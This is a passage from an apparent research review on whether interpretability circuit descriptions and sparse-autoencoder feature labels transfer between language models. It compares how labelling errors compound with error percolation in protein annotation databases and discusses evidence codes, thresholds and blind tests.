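| Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| Induction | −1 | −3 | −1 |
| Name-mover | +7 | −17 | −18 |
| S-inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |

A different group matters most in each model. The copied statement "name-mover heads produce the answer" would be roughly right for OLMoE but misleading for Pythia, which has heads with the expected attention pattern but doesn't lose accuracy without them.

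The models may be more alike than the table suggests. Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads did not change its accuracy, but it cut the right name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. In Pythia, removing the name-mover and S-inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points and put the wrong name ahead, so the late-layer part of the GPT-2 circuit seems to contribute to the task there too. The models might contain similar parts and rely on them to different degrees, as the reward models did with their formatting features.

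Xu ran the same test on three more tasks and reports that no two of the 12 combinations of task and model had the same main group of heads with a similar effect. That conclusion depends on what counts as similar, because on a task that asks which of two people lives in which city, previous-token heads mattered most in both OLMo and OLMoE, and removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points in OLMo and 38 in OLMoE.

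### The same algorithm without attention heads

Mamba is a language model with no attention heads at all. It carries information forward in a running memory, its state. The feature matching in *Towards Universality* used Mamba-130M and Pythia-160M, which have the same tokenizer and learned from the same text. These are the average correlations, with two comparisons that don't involve Mamba:

| What was compared | Average best correlation |
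|---|---|
| Pythia and Mamba | 0.68 |
| Two Pythia models trained with different seeds | 0.73 |
| Two sets of SAEs for the same Pythia model | 0.81 |

Changing the design therefore lowered the correlation only a little more than a new training run does. Random SAEs had an average correlation under 0.2. Simple features, such as those active on a single token, matched best. Complex features often had a counterpart with the same theme that activated most strongly on different examples, which lowers the correlation even if the same label would fit both.

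The paper then compares how the two models complete a repeated sequence. Suppose a text contains "Anna Smith" and later "Anna" again. In a transformer, the usual design with attention heads, a previous-token head records at "Smith" that "Anna" came before it. At the second "Anna", an induction head finds this record and raises the score of "Smith".

To find the equivalent in Mamba, the researchers replaced selected activations with those from a text in which a different word followed the first "Anna", and checked which replacements lowered the score of "Smith". The state in layer 17 mattered most. Just before that state, a convolution blends each token with its recent neighbours. It combines "Anna" and "Smith" and writes the result into the state, but only at the token after "Smith". The researchers call this delay "off by one" and don't know why Mamba works this way.

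A description such as "store each word with the word before it, and retrieve it when that earlier word recurs" is true of both models. A description in terms of attention heads isn't true of Mamba, and one that specifies the token where the storing happens would be off by one. More abstract descriptions transfer between more different models, much as general enzyme functions are conserved at lower sequence identity than exact ones. But they also give an auditor less detail to work with.

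*Towards Universality* compares the circuits only qualitatively. It also doesn't test whether the matched features connect to one another in the same way in both models, which the comparison between circuits and biological pathways would require.

### Separating the task from the model

Wilam (2026), in *What, Where, and How*, compared two code models from different families, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B, on 58 concepts of the programming language Python and 57 of Rust. For each concept, such as the "for" loop, Wilam wrote 50 prompts that use it and 50 that contain its keyword elsewhere, for instance in a comment. If A is the set of neurons active on all the prompts of the first kind and B the set for the second kind, the share of neurons specific to the concept is

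|A without B| / |A|

The concepts with the highest shares were largely the same in both models, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for Rust. For both languages, however, the share peaked at different depths, around layers 17 to 19 of 28 in Qwen and around layers 6 to 7 of 32 in DeepSeek. For a group of simple keywords such as "import" and "break", Qwen also had many active neurons as early as layers 2 and 3, while DeepSeek had almost none before layer 10.

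So someone who has studied Qwen could predict which concepts have dedicated neurons in DeepSeek, but would look for them in the wrong layers. The agreement also doesn't show that the circuits match, because two models can both devote many neurons to "import" and process it quite differently. Wilam's test of whether the neurons matter to the output covered only Python in Qwen. Four of the seven concepts clearly passed, two were marginal, and "break" failed.

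### What do shared components prove?

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether circuits that share many components work in the same way. They compared circuits within single models, so they did not need to match components between models. They used six tasks, including addition, logic and science questions, and five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. A task's circuit consisted of the components whose importance scores were in the top 10% for at least half of the task's examples. They did the same for individual neurons and repeated everything with a second attribution method.

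| | Heads and MLP blocks | Individual neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit | 89% (second method: 78%) | 4% (second method: 5%) |
| Extra accuracy lost by removing the task's own circuit instead of another task's | 0.7 points (second method: 5.4) | 29 points (second method: 27) |

So at the level of heads and blocks, removing the circuit for science questions would harm addition about as much as removing the addition circuit. With the first method, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, on a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). The two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by only 0.23, so the method affected the result more than the task did.

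Neurons are specific to a task but vary from example to example. In a preliminary test on Gemma 2 2B, SAE features behaved much the same way.

In Llama 3.2 3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. Part of a copied circuit's score in DFA's results could therefore come from including such general components, without capturing anything about the task. Scrambling the small model's scores doesn't rule this out, because it also destroys the information about which components matter in general. A better control would be to give W the small model's scores for a different task.

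### One task can involve several circuits

A circuit may not even fit a reworded version of its own task. In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) wrote 32 versions of four tasks, varying the sentence structure, the number of people or objects, or the subject matter. They found a circuit for each version in GPT-2 small, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, where the model could do the task. They then checked whether each circuit was about as faithful on another version as that version's own circuit.

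| Task | Pairs of versions | Both circuits fit | Only one fits | Neither fits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 21 | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Finding which object is in which box | 101 | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Completing a repeated sequence | 9 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 136 | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Both circuits transferred in only 32% of pairs. Counting each direction separately, 172 of 272 transfers (63%) succeeded. The total mainly reflects the box task, which supplied three quarters of the pairs. Some transfers in that task failed severely. In Qwen, the circuit for questions about the first object in the list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. Circuits for repeated sequences, the task that Mamba and transformers appear to solve with the same algorithm, transferred every time.

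Overlap predicted these results poorly. The median overlap was 0.54 for pairs where both circuits fitted, 0.55 where only one did, and 0.45 where neither did.

High faithfulness doesn't guarantee a single mechanism either. Rai and colleagues found one circuit in Llama for an equal mix of addition and box prompts. Its faithfulness was 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box task, at least as high as that of the circuits found for each task alone, neither of which worked on the other task. Describing this circuit as one algorithm would be wrong for the source model, and copying the description would repeat the mistake in the target model.

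### Different circuits can do the same work

Low overlap between two circuits doesn't prove that they work differently. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found 75 circuits for copying repeated sequences in five Pythia models, using groups of tokens that ranged from common to rare. The circuits for common and rare tokens had different connections, and the circuits for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with only one group of tokens also helped with the others. In every model above 70M parameters, the connections shared by most groups were enough to recover at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeating the search with tokens of the same frequency also produced different circuits.

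Makou and colleagues attribute this to redundant routes in the models, with the search keeping one or another depending on small differences in the data. As a check, they trained small models to follow two different rules, and the same tests did detect the difference. They did not examine individual features within the components, so specialisation at that level remains possible.

A researcher who copies a circuit description therefore needs to test its predictions in the target model, on several versions of the task. A description of several connected parts at least makes more predictions than a single label, and a failed prediction can expose an error, as the missing enzymes did for the vitamin B12 annotation. For example, the GPT-2 description predicts that removing the name-mover heads will make a model worse at choosing "Mary". Removing them from Pythia 1B instead raised accuracy by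 7 points, which is enough to reject that part of the description while keeping the part about S-inhibition heads.

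## How do labelling errors build up, and what limits them?

Tests in the target model can catch a bad copy, but many labels are already wrong in the model they come from. An automatic label is a guess based on a few dozen texts, and copying doesn't improve it. If researchers then transfer the copied labels to another model, each step adds new mistakes. Biologists have dealt with this problem for decades, and some of their safeguards would be easier to apply to features than to genes.

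### Labels that are wrong before anyone copies them

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. The researchers tested a label by having a language model write text to fit it, then checking whether the text activated the feature.

A feature in Gemma 2 9B had a label that was far too broad, "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text about HTML templates fitted this label but did not activate the feature at all. The labelling system built by He and colleagues described the feature as references to Dart, a programming language, and a text about Dart activated it more strongly than any text Neuronpedia had on record.

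GPT-5 labelled the other feature, in Llama 3.1 8B, "third-person singular present-tense verbs ending in '-s'". A sentence with the verbs "checks", "signs" and "sends" did not activate the feature, but a list of film titles containing the word "Hates" did. "Hates" is such a verb, so the label may well have fitted the examples GPT-5 saw, but it describes the feature incorrectly.

Broad labels also make a bad match hard to notice. Neuronpedia had labelled one feature in Llama 3.1 8B "technical terms related to web development and design" and another "technical terms related to databases and software development". According to He and colleagues, the first responds to HTML and CSS elements and the second to code that fills or restructures a database. If a matching method confused the two, either label would still seem to fit many of the texts that activate the other feature.

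A label can also hold for some texts and fail for others with the same meaning. Karne (2026) tested this in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. A program can convert one script into the other without loss, so the two versions of a sentence differ only in their characters. Karne ran Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and both Serbian scripts, along with reworded versions.

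Karne kept the SAE features that were active on the last token of both the original English sentence and a reworded Russian version. A language model then removed features whose labels described surface form instead of meaning. We would expect a remaining feature labelled "Olympic athletes" to be active on the same sentence in any other form. The table shows how often these features were inactive.

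| Layer (of 62) | Reworded English | Russian | Serbian, Latin script | Serbian, Cyrillic script |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

In layer 53, the features missed Serbian about four times as often as reworded English. The "Olympic athletes" feature in layer 40 missed a sentence about a Polish skier when it was written in Serbian Cyrillic, but not in the other three forms.

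The measured gap between English and Serbian is probably larger than the real one, because Karne selected features that were active on English and Russian. That selection doesn't favour either Serbian script, though, and the gap between the scripts still grew from almost nothing in layer 16 to a third more misses for Cyrillic than for Latin in layer 53. Some misses might also be features that were active earlier in the sentence but not on the last token.

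Labels from Claude Sonnet and Gemini Flash Lite gave nearly the same results, so Karne attributes the problem to the features rather than the labelling model. The ranking of the languages fits their share of web pages, which is 40 to 45% for English, 6 to 7% for Russian and less than 0.3% for Serbian. If this is the cause, a better labelling model would help only if it were given texts in several languages.

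This matters for copying labels because the target model may have learned from a different mix of languages. Its counterpart to the source model's "Olympic athletes" feature could activate on Serbian text when the source feature doesn't, or the reverse. Chen et al. and Ognev et al. matched models using mostly English text, which would not reveal this difference.

### The chance that a copied label is right

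For a copied label to be right, the source label has to be right, the matching method has to find the right counterpart, and the counterpart has to play the same role in its own model. If the chances of these are p, q and r, the chance that all three hold is

P = p × q × r

The value of r is close to 1 for labels that describe only what activates a feature, but it can be much lower for labels that describe a feature's effect, as it was for the formatting features in reward models.

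Suppose p = 0.8, q = 0.9 and r = 0.95. These values are invented, and 0.8 is high given that Meng and colleagues inspected 200 features by hand and found that only 23 had an accurate label. The product is 0.68, so almost a third of the copied labels would be wrong, even though each step fails at most a fifth of the time.

Suppose researchers copy the labels from model 1 to model 2, then from model 2 to model 3, and so on. The source label can be wrong from the start only once, but each copy brings another chance of a bad match or a changed role. After n copies,

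P = p × (q × r)ⁿ

which gives 58% after two copies, 50% after three and 37% after five.

The formula is exact if q is the success rate among features with correct labels, and r is the rate among those that also have the correct counterpart. In practice, researchers measure the three rates on different sets of features, so multiplying them assumes that the errors are independent. That is unlikely, because a feature that is hard to label is often also hard to match. In Gerasimov and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 could predict from the labels alone which features would reappear in another SAE.

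Suppose half of the features are easy (p = 0.95, q = 0.99, r = 0.99) and half are hard (p = 0.65, q = 0.81, r = 0.91). The averages of p, q and r are still 0.8, 0.9 and 0.95.

| Copies made | If all features were alike | Easy half | Hard half | Both halves together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| 1 | 68% | 93% | 48% | 71% |
| 3 | 50% | 89% | 26% | 58% |
| 5 | 37% | 86% | 14% | 50% |

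Assuming independence makes the overall result look worse than it is, but hides how bad the labels in the hard half become. An average of 58% is little use to an auditor who doesn't know which half a label belongs to.

Independence also fails when several steps share a blind spot. If researchers label, match and check features on English text only, a feature that misses Serbian text will pass all three steps. Its label may then appear in five models, but the repetition doesn't confirm the label because all five copies come from a single guess.

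Researchers could avoid the chain by always copying from model 1. The labels on every later model would then have the 68% accuracy of a single copy, if model 1 could be matched equally well to each of them. More distant models will usually be harder to match. But with these numbers, three steps preserve only 63% of the correct labels (0.855³), so a direct copy to the fourth model is better as long as it preserves more than that.

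### How errors percolate through a database

Annotators of gene databases can copy from any earlier entry, which may itself be a copy, so the copying doesn't follow a single chain. Walter Gilks and colleagues published a probabilistic model of this process in 2002. *Percolation of annotation errors through hierarchically structured protein sequence databases* (Gilks, Audit and colleagues, 2005) extended it to databases organised in levels. *Can inferred provenance and its visualisation be used to detect erroneous annotation?* (Bell, Collison and Lord, 2013) summarises the main result, which is that accuracy declines as the database grows.

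A minimal model, simpler than a real database and not taken from Gilks's papers, is enough to show why. Suppose a share Q of the N annotations in a database are right. For each new entry, there is a chance e that someone does an experiment, which we'll assume is always right. Otherwise an annotator copies from a randomly chosen earlier entry, and a right annotation stays right with probability s. The expected share after adding one entry is

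Q′ = (N × Q + e + (1 − e) × s × Q) / (N + 1)

In the long run, Q approaches e / (1 − (1 − e) × s). The table uses s = 0.9 and starts from a database in which every annotation is right.

| Size of database | No new experiments | Experiments for 5% of new entries | Experiments for 20% of new entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original size | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 10 times | 79% | 81% | 86% |
| 100 times | 63% | 68% | 79% |
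| 1,000 times | 50% | 59% | 76% |
| Long run | 0% | 34% | 71% |

In this model, accuracy falls because annotators increasingly copy from entries that were themselves copied, even though the copying method never gets worse. If annotators copied only from entries backed by experiments, at least 90% of the annotations would be right however large the database grew, but they often don't know which entries those are.

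Occasionally a misspelling makes a chain of copied annotations visible. *Annotation inconsistencies beyond sequence similarity-based function prediction* reports 99 protein entries with the description "Putaitve", a misspelling of "putative". Automatic copying is the obvious explanation, because people are very unlikely to have made the same typing error 99 times, and 62 of the proteins fall into eight families with similar sequences. Curators have since corrected many of the early entries, but in *Propagation, detection and correction of errors using the sequence database network*, Goudey, Geard and colleagues (2022) still found the misspelling in 83 GenBank records and in 46 records in RefSeq, which is meant to be higher quality.

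Bell and colleagues followed whole sentences through successive releases of UniProt. In 2012, the automatically annotated part contained 26.7 million sentences, but only about 8,000 different ones. Across UniProt, over 8,000 sentences remained in other entries after disappearing from the entry where they first appeared. Bell and colleagues checked some of these and judged about 30% erroneous and another 35% inconsistent. A removal is evidently a good reason to check the copies, although a sentence can also be removed for harmless reasons.

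Errors can also spread when researchers use old labels as training data. He and colleagues first trained their labelling system to imitate Neuronpedia's default labels. At that stage, it labelled one Llama feature "references to naval ships and their specifications", but none of the texts written to fit that label activated the feature. They then had the system propose several labels for each feature, and trained it to prefer the labels whose matching texts activated the feature most strongly. After two rounds, the label mentioned the building, commissioning and cancellation of Royal Navy ships, and every text written to fit it activated the feature. The improvement came from using activations, which don't depend on earlier labels.

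### Recording where a label came from

The Gene Ontology attaches an evidence code to each annotation. IDA stands for "inferred from direct assay", a laboratory test of the gene's product, and IMP means that biologists inferred the function from what happened in a mutant. ISS is for sequence or structural similarity and IEA for electronic annotation. Dai and colleagues give the breakdown for *Arabidopsis thaliana*, the most thoroughly studied plant:

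| Evidence for a gene's function | Share of genes |
|---|---|
| Mutants | 19.2% |
| Other experiments | 24.5% |
| Only similarity or other computational inference | 30.4% |
| Only codes that don't lead back to evidence, such as "inferred by curator" | 19.7% |
| No annotation | 6.2% |

A biologist can use the codes to leave out everything but experiments, and Jones and colleagues needed them to estimate separate error rates.

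Codes for feature labels could show whether a label was written from activating texts, tested on fresh texts, tested by ablation, or copied from another model. Neuronpedia already records which language model wrote a label, so Karne could compare labelling models, as could He and colleagues, but no standard codes exist for the rest. Adding a code when a program writes or copies a label takes almost no effort, while reconstructing it years later may be impossible. The code also has to change each time a label is copied, or readers will mistake an inferred function for an experimental one, as Chen and Zhang found.

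Storing a confidence score with each label would take equally little work, because most methods for matching features already produce a correlation or cosine that could serve as one. Goudey and colleagues point out that in genomics, annotation programs often calculate a confidence score, but databases rarely store it. The next annotator therefore treats a doubtful annotation as certain, and the uncertainty compounds with every copy.

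Evidence codes show what kind of evidence supports an annotation, but correcting an error also requires a link to its source. Levy and colleagues could correct the glutamate dehydrogenase entry because it named the publication the annotation came from. Such links are often missing or broken. Goudey and colleagues found that 73% of 123 million bacterial records in GenBank had structured information about where the annotation came from. Around 10% of those records pointed to a record that curators had since removed or merged with another.

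For a feature label, the link would need to identify the SAE, the layer and feature number, the texts, the labelling model and, for a copied label, the map and the source feature. Unlike a laboratory experiment, the labelling can be rerun from the record, as long as the SAE and the texts are still online. Keeping old versions available mostly takes storage and discipline.

With such links, a correction could reach every copy automatically. A shared dictionary like SharedSAE is simpler still, because all the models use one label for each feature and there are no copies to find. But a new mistake in a label also reaches all the models at once.

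### Thresholds for each kind of feature

A single similarity cut-off is too strict for some protein families and too lenient for others. Audit and colleagues therefore calculated a separate error rate for each enzyme class when they re-annotated known enzymes. They found no errors in 755 of the 827 classes. Among the classes with more than one error, the worst had 3 errors in 22 assignments, or 13.6%. Their web server displays the class's error rate next to each prediction, so users don't have to rely on the average of 0.15%.

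In some classes, the problem was instead that the method recovered few known members with full confidence. Among cellulases, enzymes that break down plant fibre, it recovered only 19 of 104. A biologist would need other evidence for most of the rest.

The case for doing the same with features is strong, given how much results have varied by layer, language and type of feature. But nobody can set these thresholds by intuition. Schnoes and colleagues concluded that it is hard to predict even which protein families will have more errors without examining each one.

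Researchers would need a set of checked matches for each kind of feature. To estimate an error rate of about 10% to within 5 percentage points, they would have to check roughly 140 labels of each kind. With 20 kinds, that comes to 2,800 checks for each pair of models, or about 230 hours of work at five minutes per check. If an automatic test could replace most of the human checks, the process would take little human time.

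### General labels and "function unknown"

When the evidence is thin, a careful annotator uses a more general term. If a protein clearly belongs to an enzyme superfamily but its exact reaction is uncertain, the annotator can stop after the first one or two parts of the EC number. Most of the errors that Schnoes and colleagues found were overpredictions, meaning annotations more specific than the evidence supported, and this habit would have prevented them.

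Replacing a specific gene annotation with a broader one works because the general term follows from the specific one. Every enzyme that oxidises ethanol is an enzyme that oxidises something, so the broader annotation remains true. This doesn't hold for feature labels. A feature that is active only on Dart code is not active on programming code in general, so replacing "Dart" with "programming" makes a true label misleading. We could keep the general label accurate by rewording it, for example as "some kind of programming code, exact trigger unknown".

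Free-text labels also have no agreed hierarchy. A program can move up one level from an EC number, but for "names of appeal-court judges" it would have to choose between "judges", "names" and "legal terms". Researchers could have a language model build a hierarchy for a particular dictionary, but they would have to maintain it as new models brought new features.

Sometimes even a general label is not justified. The Gene Ontology marks these cases with the code ND, which stands for "no biological data available". This is more informative than a blank, which could mean that nobody has looked.

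Automatic labelling usually gives every feature a label, whether or not its top texts have anything in common. The labels often come with scores, so users can set a minimum score and mark features below it as "unknown". Discarding labels reduces coverage, as it did in SharedSAE. In the invented example with easy and hard features, marking the hard half as unknown would raise accuracy after three copies from 58% to 89%, but leave half of the features without a label, possibly including the ones an auditor needs.

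### Expert curation

Hand-curated entries have been the most reliable in gene databases, but there are few of them. Goudey and colleagues also mention strong disagreement between annotators about protein function.

Feature labels have had far less attention from experts. Researchers inspect samples, but no dictionary has a reviewed section comparable to Swiss-Prot. In Karne's study, native speakers received $125 to $200 for judging 200 sentence pairs, or $0.63 to $1.00 per pair. As a rough estimate, one human judgment for each feature in a dictionary of 16,384 would cost about $10,000 to $16,000 at that rate. GPT-4o-mini could write all the labels for about $3.

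Checking a label takes longer than comparing two sentences, so the real figure would be higher. It makes more sense for people to review the most important labels, such as those for deception or refusal, and make these the preferred sources for copying. In the percolation model, a small set of trusted entries limits errors much more if people copy from it directly than if it is mixed in with other entries.

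### Blind tests

Biologists also compare annotation methods in an open contest, the Critical Assessment of Functional Annotation (CAFA), which *LAFA* describes. The organisers publish a list of protein sequences, and teams submit predicted functions as Gene Ontology terms. Curators then add new annotations to the databases, and the organisers score the predictions against them. Teams can't tune their methods to the answers because those don't exist yet when they submit.

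Two of the usual scores are Fmax and Smin. A method gives each predicted term a confidence, and Fmax is the method's highest F1 score at any confidence cut-off. Smin is the smallest distance in meaning between the predicted and true terms at any cut-off, so lower is better. *Evaluating completeness, coherence, and consistency of genome-scale function annotations* notes that both scores evaluate proteins one at a time. They would not penalise a method for predicting that a microbe has only one enzyme of the vitamin B12 pathway.

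The fourth round collected new annotations for five years. *On the state of protein function prediction* (Ramola, De Paolis Kaluza and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 148 methods from 70 research groups on 46,205 proteins. Predictions had clearly improved since the second round, although several older methods still made the top ten in many tests. For the fifth round, the organisers worked with the data science platform Kaggle, and the best entries beat all earlier methods. *Advances in Protein Function Prediction from the Fifth CAFA Challenge* (De Paolis Kaluza, Ramola and colleagues, 2026) credits protein language models, predicted 3D structures and the growing number of experimental annotations. A sixth round opened in October 2025 with $50,000 in prizes (Friedberg, 2025, *The Sixth Critical Assessment of protein Function Annotation*).

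The most recent scores come from LAFA, which runs the same kind of test continuously. PROTEA, the leading entry, published these results for 7,401 proteins that gained annotations between September 2025 and March 2026. The score is a version of F1 that gives more weight to specific terms, and its maximum is 1.

| Method | No earlier annotations | Annotations only in other parts of GO | Some annotations in the same part of GO | Overall |
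|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROTEA | 0.477 | 0.482 | 0.215 | 0.391 |
| TransFew, the previous leader | 0.428 | 0.485 | 0.230 | 0.381 |
| PROTEA, similarity search only | 0.412 | 0.394 | 0.165 | 0.324 |

Copying annotations from similar proteins still gets more than four fifths of the best score. All the scores are low, partly because a correct prediction counts as an error until someone confirms it.

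Methods do worst at predicting a protein's undiscovered functions when some of its functions in the same part of GO are already known. Ramola and colleagues saw the same weakness in the fourth round and called for a new class of methods. A feature with a good label for what activates it but no label for its effect is in a similar position.

Each study of copied feature labels has used its own models, features and scores, so their results are hard to compare. Frameworks such as FADE provide common scores, but not a common set of hidden answers. Organisers of a CAFA-style challenge for features could pick a new model, collect predicted labels for a fixed list of its features, and only then run the hidden texts and ablations. The wait would be short, since 10,000 ablations would take about three hours at the speed of Li's experiments on image models. The larger difficulties would be running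 a big model and agreeing on the scores. The organisers would also have to keep the test features off public sites, since labelling systems now train on the labels published there.

### Copying or labelling afresh

The simplest way to stop errors from building up is not to copy labels at all. A fresh label avoids the risks of a bad match and a changed role, so its chance of being right is just that of a new automatic label, p′. Copying is more accurate only if

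p × q × r > p′

With the illustrative values, q × r is 0.855, so the source label would have to be 1.17 times as likely to be right as a fresh one. An ordinary automatic label can't meet this condition if the same system writes both the source label and the fresh one. A carefully tested source label with p = 0.98 would be right 84% of the time after one copy and 72% after two, compared with 80% for a fresh label.

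Labelling models are also improving. He and colleagues compared labels for the same features from Neuronpedia's default model, two stronger models and their own system. They measured how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature, how well the label distinguishes texts that activate the feature from those that don't, and how well it captures the feature's effect on the output. These are averages over two layers in each of three models, on a scale from 0 to 100:

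| Source of the labels | Texts written from the label | Activating texts | Effect on output |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (default) | 27.4 | 57.3 | 59.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 68.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-5 | 40.5 | 70.6 | 62.5 |
| He and colleagues' system | 48.6 | 73.5 | 67.1 |

A researcher who copied the default labels to a new model would start with much worse labels than one who had GPT-5 or Claude write new ones. The stronger models improved descriptions of activating texts by 11 to 13 points, but descriptions of effects by only about 3. The system built by He and colleagues did better on effects, but they train it separately for each model, which adds to the cost. It might also favour cases with the strongest activation, because its training rewards the highest activation a label can produce.

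One-shot labels are already so cheap that saving money on them is a poor reason to copy labels from another model. But labelling afresh requires features to label, and training an SAE to find them costs far more than the labels. A linear map can avoid that cost by carrying labels to a model that has no SAE. Fresh labels also don't show which features in two models correspond, so anyone comparing the models still has to match them.

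Copying is most attractive for labels whose evidence took a lot of work to gather, such as a series of ablations or an expert review. Many of these labels describe effects, so it makes sense to copy their tests too and rerun them in the new model.

For other labels, researchers could both copy and relabel, then compare the results. With the illustrative values, the copied label is right 68% of the time and the fresh one 80%. If their errors are independent, both are right for 55% of features and both wrong for 6%. If two right labels always agree and two wrong ones agree by chance 5% of the time, more than 99% of the labels that agree would be right. If the same labelling model wrote both and repeats its mistakes, so that wrong labels agree half of the time, the figure falls to about 95%. In either case, the two labels would disagree for over 40% of features, which researchers could then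 test further or mark as unknown.
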